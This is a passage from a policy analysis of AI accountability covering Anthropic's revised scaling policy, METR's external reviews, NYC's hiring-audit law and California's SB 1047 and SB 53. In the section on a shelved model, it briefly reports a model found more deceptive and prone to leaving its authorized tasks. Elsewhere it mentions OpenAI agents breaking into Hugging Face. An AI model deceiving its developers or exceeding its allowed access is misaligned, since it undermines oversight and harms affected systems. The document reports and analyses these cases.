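| Outside review | Expert input on the company's assessments (2024) | Published review, compulsory in some cases |
| Public reporting | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards (2024) | Risk Reports every three to six months, with redactions disclosed |
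| Staff access to unredacted Risk Reports | All staff with regular clearance (early 2026) | At least 200 employees |

The change to the first row matters most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the whole policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without safeguards that keep risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

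In the policy, Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

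In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had mixed views of the company's rewritten safety policy. They preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, and they valued the new Risk Reports, though these still rely largely on self-reporting. They worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

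Anthropic expanded reporting and outside review while it loosened its testing rules. The commitment it weakened most could have cost it the most money.

### When tests no longer separate models

A capability test can show that a model is below a threshold only as long as models fail it. In 2024, Anthropic was measuring autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human needs. That length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reached up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, the best models now complete most of the older ones, and a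 high score is no longer much evidence of how close a model is to replacing a researcher.

Anthropic ran into this problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it conceded that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

The Risk Report it published that month relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The survey's problems included its sample size and the framing of its questions, and METR's earlier research had found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to such surveys. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied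 substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites.

Anthropic's threshold used to be a test score. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company's progress accelerates dramatically. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would have had without much help from AI, and AI must plausibly be a substantial cause.

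Because progress compounds, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples its computing power and triples the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. A doubling is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI once its researchers use AI every day. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition again and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize."

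Wording matters when a threshold depends on judgment. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

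Then on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The words "or expect" in the policy allow for this. Although the framework was built around testing, no test result settled whether Anthropic had met its most serious threshold. The company relied on judgment, as it had in August, but this time reached the more cautious answer instead of the more reassuring one.

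Meeting the threshold makes an outside review compulsory if the next Risk Report has significant redactions. It also triggers planned measures, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and having AI search them for signs of trouble, but it does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The S-1 adds a safeguard the framework lacks, since investors can sue over a material misstatement in it. This protects people who buy the shares but not people whom a model might harm.

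### How much outsiders can check

METR published its own findings five days before the filing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees spent eleven weeks on the work. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

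METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's baseline may differ from the one in Anthropic's policy, but even if the two were the same, the benchmark data could not show whether the speed-up was above or below a factor of two.

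Much of the other evidence is secret. The evaluator METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is a respectable concern because faster progress elsewhere is one of the dangers at issue. Because of the redactions, however, readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could support several different ones.

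METR used its access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have happened already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic's announcement came five days after METR's findings, so METR may have influenced it. But Anthropic had seen the same data, and the standard it said it had met was about expectations.

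METR's position is still weak in that it depends on each company's consent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the August report, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expected future reviews to be on different terms. METR also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its past partners, and any of them can decline to invite it back.

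Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

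Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without seeing the investigation's findings. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

### A model that failed its tests

Companies sometimes act on bad test results even when doing so hurts their business. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

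This seems to have been a serious safety decision. OpenAI gave up a flagship release while competing closely with Anthropic and Google, and it has since said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The setback was limited, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. The tests also concerned the model's behavior, so the episode is weaker evidence about capability thresholds than about testing in general. OpenAI also made the decision itself, and METR could have criticized a release but not prevented it.

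### The dispute over evaluators

Some campaigners for strict limits on AI think that organizations like METR do more harm than good. They argue that an evaluation can only prevent harm if somebody must act on the result, and that no law forbids a company to release a model with dangerous abilities. Evaluation also attracts money and talented people that could otherwise go toward campaigning for such a law. Another objection is that evaluators reverse the burden of proof. In their view, a company should have to show that a model is safe before proceeding, but instead it can carry on until an outsider shows that the model is dangerous. They also doubt that evaluators are independent, because evaluators rely on companies for access and often come from the same social circles as the companies' staff.

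Defenders reply that the European Union, California, New York and other places now have AI laws, and that evaluators' work often helped to get them passed and taken seriously. Legislators can require outside testing more easily when organizations already know how to do it, whereas a new agency would need to invent the methods and win much more political support. Some defenders compare this with American drug regulation. It was only in 1962, after a public scandal, that Congress made drug companies prove that their products worked, and it could do so partly because earlier laws had already built up a regulator.

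Defenders concede more on the burden of proof, and many would like companies to have to demonstrate safety first. But in most places, they argue, a technology is legal until a legislature restricts it, so people who want restrictions have to make the case for them, and test results are part of that case. Test results can also weaken the case, because an official who hears that a model cannot yet help with a weapon may decide that restrictions are not urgent.

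The critics are right that outside evaluators cannot stop a release. Their claim about talent is harder to assess, because it depends on what the evaluators would otherwise be doing. Someone who enjoys building difficult tests for models might have gone to work for an AI company rather than for a campaign. The order of events supports the defenders, since companies adopted published frameworks voluntarily before California's SB 53 required them. Evaluators can also do more than test models. In August 2026, METR investigated and published its findings on an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR could do this because it already had the staff.

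### Who writes the tests

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that policymakers treat evaluations as though they were technical standards, like those for medical devices or food safety. Subject experts usually write such a standard, and the affected parties have to reach some agreement on it. A test then checks whether a product meets the standard. In AI, the paper argues, the test came first and took the standard's place, so nobody had to agree on one.

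As a result, a company can gain a reputation as an expert on child safety or elections by creating a test for the subject. The difficulty of testing also becomes a reason to delay regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and called for funding to improve it. Abdu and Jacobs read this testimony as a case for delaying regulation, but that goes beyond the passage they quote, in which Amodei asks for research to make a testing regime work. They are more persuasive on how companies use tests, since a developer with many competing evaluations to choose from can pick the ones that suit it.

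Abdu and Jacobs do not object to evaluation as such, but they want standards to come first, with the public interest represented when both are written. They doubt that making tests more like standards would be enough. Anthropic partly agrees with them. It writes in its policy that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate.

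Spelda and Stritecky (2025) similarly conclude in *Security practices in AI development* that companies' safety claims became acceptable more because of the practices surrounding the tests, such as announcements and research programs, than because of anything the tests could guarantee. Even ordinary software has too many possible paths to test them all. A program with 30 yes-or-no branches can run in 2³⁰ ways, or more than a billion, so its testers have to infer its reliability from a sample, and language models are even harder to test.

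Scores also influence what companies build. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six developers compete for 51 groups of customers, while investors, a regulator and the media react to benchmark scores and accidents. Each developer's model has six abilities. Its benchmark score is a weighted sum of those abilities, and custom
satisfaction is a similar sum weighted by what customers need. Developers gradually learn which abilities raise their scores and invest in them. Because the benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than customers do, scores and satisfaction diverge.

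Keeping test questions secret is a common remedy. In the simulation, it narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. For example, a hypothetical model that rates 0.7 on reasoning and 0.5 on knowledge would score 0.57 on a medical benchmark that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning. If the secret questions happened to be split evenly between the two, the model would score 0.60 despite being no better at medicine.

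Dave and colleagues present this as a source of hypotheses rather than a prediction, and they leave out the internal tests that frameworks rely on. Developers want high scores on public benchmarks, but when these tests measure dangerous abilities, a low score is more convenient, and a developer can get one by testing badly.

### Testing and the promise to stop

Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards is the clearest candidate for a displaced mechanism. It was a live option because it was in force until February 2026. But it was voluntary, and no outside body could enforce it, so the loss to accountability, as Bovens defines it, was smaller than it sounds.

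Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) gave two other reasons for weakening the promise when it announced the rewrite. Capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, and the science of evaluation was too immature to give decisive answers. To keep a promise to stop at a threshold, a company must be able to tell when a model has reached it, and by early 2026 Anthropic could not do this well with its tests. Because the company had tied its strongest commitment to a measurement, the commitment became harder to apply as the measurement got worse. Critics of testing usually describe a different problem, in which a good test result makes another check seem unnecessary. Anthropic also introduced more outside review in the same rewrite.

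The promise to pause would probably have weakened anyway. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own safeguards partly conditional on its rivals' behavior. A company that expects to lose its position by pausing has a reason not to promise a pause, however good its tests are. Only a rule that applied to every developer would have removed that reason.

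## New York City's bias audit for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use certain hiring software in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Discrimination law already covered hiring, so the city is a good place to see whether a compulsory audit weakens people's ability to sue.

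### What employers have to do

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which collects the statute, the rules and the city's guidance, shows how the law works. It covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output," such as a score or ranking, about people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. An employer that uses such a tool must:

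- have an independent auditor compare, every year, how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities;
- publish a summary of the results on its website before using the tool; and
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

An employer can meet the notice requirement by posting a notice on its careers page. The notice must explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation, but this law does not require the employer to offer another process.

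Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer that used an unaudited tool all year would owe at most $547,500.

The law does not set a score that a tool has to reach. The city's guidance says that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit's results. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, can therefore fine an employer for having no audit but not for publishing one with terrible results. In Bovens's terms, the employer has to provide information, but the agency has no power to judge what that information shows about bias.

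### From the first bill to the final rules

The council's first bill proposed a broader audit than the final version. *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarizes that bill.

| | First bill, 2020 | Law, 2021 | Final rules, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who arranges the audit | Seller of the tool | Employer or employment agency | Same |
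| Groups covered | All those in the city's discrimination law, including age and disability | At least sex, race and ethnicity | The same groups and their combinations, with an option to omit ratios for very small groups |
| Decisions covered | Hiring and any term of employment | Hiring and promotion | Same |
| Who receives the results | Buyer of the tool | Public | Public, with applicant numbers |
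| Notice to candidates | Within 30 days of use | Ten business days before use | Same |

Some of these changes strengthened the law, since the public could now see the results and candidates would hear about the tool in advance. The agency also tightened its definition of an independent auditor. The first draft of its rules excluded only people involved in using or developing the tool, but the final version also excludes anyone who works for, or has a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor.

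Moving the duty from sellers to employers made the audit harder to carry out. Most employers lease their tools, so an auditor may have to persuade a vendor to hand over data, even though the law places no duties on vendors. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes that move mainly to the city's limited power over companies based elsewhere.

The definition of "substantially assist" also left many tools outside the law. Under the final rules, a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore covers a software score that gets 40% of the weight when an interview and references get 30% each, but not when the interview also gets 40%, even though a low score can still lead to an applicant's rejection. The first draft of the rules had also covered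 outputs that "modify" other conclusions, but the agency removed that word three months later. It attributed its changes in general to public comments but did not say who had asked for this one.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people working with the law, many of them auditors, and analyzed 46 comments on the last draft of the rules. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of a covered tool. In the comments, vendors asked for narrower definitions, exceptions and more control over audits. Civil society groups often wanted the agency to drop the "substantially assist" condition, while industry wanted to keep it. Because the phrase was already in the statute, the agency couldn't remove it by rule and could only have defined it more broadly.

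Auditors have a commercial interest in a broader law, and some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves. But the vendors did ask for a narrower law in their comments. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the law's neglect of disability, pregnancy and age to industry lobbying.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 80 of the 200 men and 45 of the 150 women it screens. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives an impact ratio of 1.00 for men and 30/40 = 0.75 for women.

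Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline, regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces many workplace discrimination laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb." The ratio in the example is 0.75, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time, even if the tool treated men and women alike. The ratio is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio, after which the employer can keep using the tool.

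The ratio is unstable for small groups. The city's rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit," in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The sample includes 12 Asian women, and if one more of them had scored above the median, the ratio would have been about 0.44.

Applicants who do not state their sex or race cause a bigger problem. Suppose 30 more people in the first example had left their sex blank, and all 30 were women. If the tool had rejected them all, the women's selection rate would have been 45/180 = 25% and their ratio 0.63. If it had selected them all, the rate would have been 75/180 ≈ 42% and the ratio 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to published audits, 83% of which lacked demographic data for some applicants. Where the audits gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge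 that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the rest, the share fell to 28%.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with whom the employer hires. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates perfect equality. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate while the impact ratio is still 1.00.

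Some kinds of unfairness don't affect the ratios. A tool could reject every applicant over 50, or everyone with a particular disability, and still have perfect ratios for sex and race. The auditor also doesn't have to check validity, which is whether the scores predict how well people do the job. Selecting applicants at random would tend to produce ratios near 1.00 in a large pool, but it would be a poor way to find people who can do the job well.

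The audit also leaves out people who never applied. The city's guidance exempts software that searches a bank of résumés, contacts potential candidates or invites applications. If such software mostly invites men, no selection rate includes the women it passes over.

### How many employers published an audit

In the fall of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as job seekers would. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After verifying the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

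These numbers are low, but they do not show that the other employers broke the law. If the students found no audit, the employer may use no hiring software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may have posted the audit somewhere they did not look. A missing notice is even weaker evidence, because employers can send notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

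Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well recommend this, because a ratio below 0.8 can help someone suing for discrimination, and losing such a suit can cost far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, or that employers with bad results were hiding them. Auditors told the researchers that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule.

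Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Each audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%, so this result conflicts less with the earlier study than it appears to. Some of the audits were nearly worthless, including at least one in which the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator.

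Companies still presented the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases." One auditor wrote that tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. These companies used the audit as a proxy for safety, although the city had never set a standard for a tool to pass.

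The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. He concluded that it was "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city's agency had found one. These possible breaches are unproven, and the vague definition makes them hard to prove, but the gap suggests that the agency was not checking carefully.

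The comptroller also criticized the agency's handling of complaints and its record-keeping. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of his 13 recommendations. Their post is on the blog of DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in telling employers to expect stricter enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) gives some independent reason to expect it, describing an agency with more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner. It is less clear whether he will use those resources to police hiring software.

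### Lawsuits over hiring software

Local Law 144 does not change existing discrimination law. Under one section, nothing in the law limits a candidate's right to sue or the power of the city's Commission on Human Rights to enforce its own rules. Even a perfect audit gives an employer no safe harbor from discrimination claims. The agency that enforces the law refers discrimination complaints to the commission.

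The most prominent lawsuit over hiring software is in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells such software, in 2023. He claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join his age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company in June 2026.

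Workday is now trying to break up the group. In November 2026 it argued that it is only a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions, and that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also said that the plaintiffs' expert had not analyzed age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. The judge will hear both sides on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

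The case shows that liability can cover what the city's audit leaves out, although the plaintiffs may lose and the case is not about New York's law. Mobley is suing a vendor, and Local Law 144 places no duties on vendors. His claims include age and disability discrimination, which the audit does not measure. The dispute over age data also suggests that a broader audit could have helped the plaintiffs, because employers and vendors would have had a reason to collect the data if auditors had to report results by age.

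Regulators have used discrimination law too. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a case over hiring software that automatically rejected older applicants.

### What New York gave up

When the council passed the audit requirement, it included a section preserving existing discrimination law, which is strong evidence that it did not see the audit as a substitute for lawsuits. Lawmakers elsewhere didn't treat an audit as sufficient either. Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), and Colorado passed a law on AI discrimination in 2024.

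The council could also have passed the 2020 bill as first written, but that bill relied on an audit too. It was a better version of the same mechanism, with duties for vendors and attention to age and disability, which the city lost when the council narrowed the bill. Lobbying and the city's limited jurisdiction explain much of that loss, and both would have been obstacles to any other rule for vendors.

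If the audit crowded out anything, it was more likely regulation of software that assigns work or disciplines employees. A local coalition opposed Local Law 144 because it covered only hiring decisions, and wanted regulators to examine these other uses as well. Passing the audit requirement may have made that seem less urgent. But the council has since returned to the subject. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires the city to study and report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. The drafting history doesn't show that council members were ready to regulate these other uses in 2021 and held back because they had the audit.

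In New York, liability probably weakened the audit more than the reverse, because the fear of lawsuits gave employers a reason to keep bad results private. The council could encourage publication by barring plaintiffs from using the results in court, but the audit would then weaken liability.

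## California's change from liability and audits to published frameworks

New York City's council required an audit but did not change people's right to sue. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of frontier models to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have created a new form of liability by letting the state sue them over harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 does not include the audit or the duty of care.

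### The two bills compared

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The later law, SB 53, as signed (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025), keeps the computing threshold but places most duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The middle column of the table describes a stronger draft of SB 53 from July 2025.

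| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No requirement |
| Enforcement before harm | Court orders; penalties for imminent threats | Penalties for violations, some after a grace period | Penalties for breaking reporting rules or the company's own framework |
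| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Same deadlines, fewer kinds of incident |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle the risk of serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

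The liability in SB 1047 was narrow. Only the attorney general could have sued under its duty of care, so an injured person would have gained no new right. When SB 1047 failed, the state lost the chance to sue under a standard written for AI. Both bills left existing law in place, so someone harmed by a model in California can still sue for negligence.

A published framework appears in every column. SB 1047 also used it to support liability. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care was to consider the quality of its safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive." Under SB 53, the attorney general can penalize a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise as little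 as possible.

The penalties are also much smaller. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to them.

SB 53 also requires developers to report fewer thefts of model weights than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report a theft if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a theft, even one by a foreign government, only if it results in death or injury.

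### The governor's reasons

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models SB 1047 covered. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security," because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't account for whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He argued that any rule should be based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

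Newsom's veto message did not mention audits or the duty of care. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols and wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable." He cited the federal AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks, as one of several expert efforts that could inform policy. But he did not present that work as a reason to forgo a state law, and he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

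The governor's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not fully explain why he signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it takes no more account of where people use a model. It also mostly exempts developers with less revenue, however dangerous their models. If scope had been his main objection, he should have objected to SB 53 too. The working group he convened may have changed his mind, or he may have found a large-model law acceptable once it required less of the companies.

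Business groups had objected to the requirements themselves. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for vetoing the bill, which it said would have stifled innovation and put California's position in AI at "tremendous risk."

### What the working group recommended

Newsom asked the academic and policy leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to advise on rules for frontier AI. Their group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., June 2025), took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

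Much of the report is about transparency, including its limits. The group wrote that publishing information provides a foundation for accountability but is "often insufficient" without some way to verify it. Developers can disclose only what they know, and they don't fully understand the risks of their own models. The group also warned that readers may take pre-release test results as assurances of safety. It wanted companies to publish how much time and access outside testers had, who paid them and what they were free to disclose.

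Bommasani and colleagues called third-party risk assessment "essential" because thousands of outsiders are willing to look for flaws, come from more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and have no commercial ties to the developer. The main obstacle was that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or even a lawsuit. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection from such penalties. Bommasani and colleagues endorsed this protection and called it a safe harbor, though it would cover the people testing a model rather than the company that built it.

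This differs from the audit in SB 1047, where the developer would hire the auditor and so create the kind of tie the group wanted to avoid. The report supports outside scrutiny in general more clearly than it supports a mandatory yearly audit. SB 53 as signed contains neither the audit nor the protection for researchers. It requires developers to describe how they use third parties and to summarize how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each model, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

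SB 53 follows the group's recommendation on incident reporting more closely. The group proposed mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users, and the law sets up a channel for both.

### How audits entered SB 53 and left it

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the state Senate passed it 37 to 0. Wiener added the transparency rules after the working group had reported. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, then explained why the bill also needed audits. The committee's staff wrote that the public should not expect complete honesty from developers who assess themselves, just as a teacher would not expect it from students grading their own exams.

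The analysis treated the shortage of qualified auditors as a serious objection, but argued that a requirement starting in 2030 would give the market time to grow and that creating such a market was a proper job for government. Auditors would have checked whether a company had followed its published protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. Wiener agreed to the amendment, and the committee passed the bill 10–0.

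The audits were gone by September 5. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns." Other changes in the same period:

- reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- took whistleblower protection away from contractors, who include outside red teamers and auditors;
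- made companies' assessments of models they use internally confidential, with only summaries going to the state; and
- overrode any local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The analysis does not say who objected to the audits, but industry's position on transparency is better documented. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked the state to drop the new transparency report and let developers rely on model cards, which many already published with new models. The signed law keeps the report but lets a developer put the required information in a model card.

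Anthropic supported the final bill. In a letter that the committee quoted, the company welcomed disclosure requirements in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said SB 53 would formalize what it and other leading developers already did. The trade groups still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further, and called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

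### SB 53 in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by design the public can see only part of how it works. Anyone can read a company's framework and its reports on new models. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law. Outsiders will have no official count of incidents until the office publishes its first summary, which is due from January 1, 2027, and will combine incidents without naming the companies. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due at the same time. A penalty would be more visible because the attorney general has to seek it in court.

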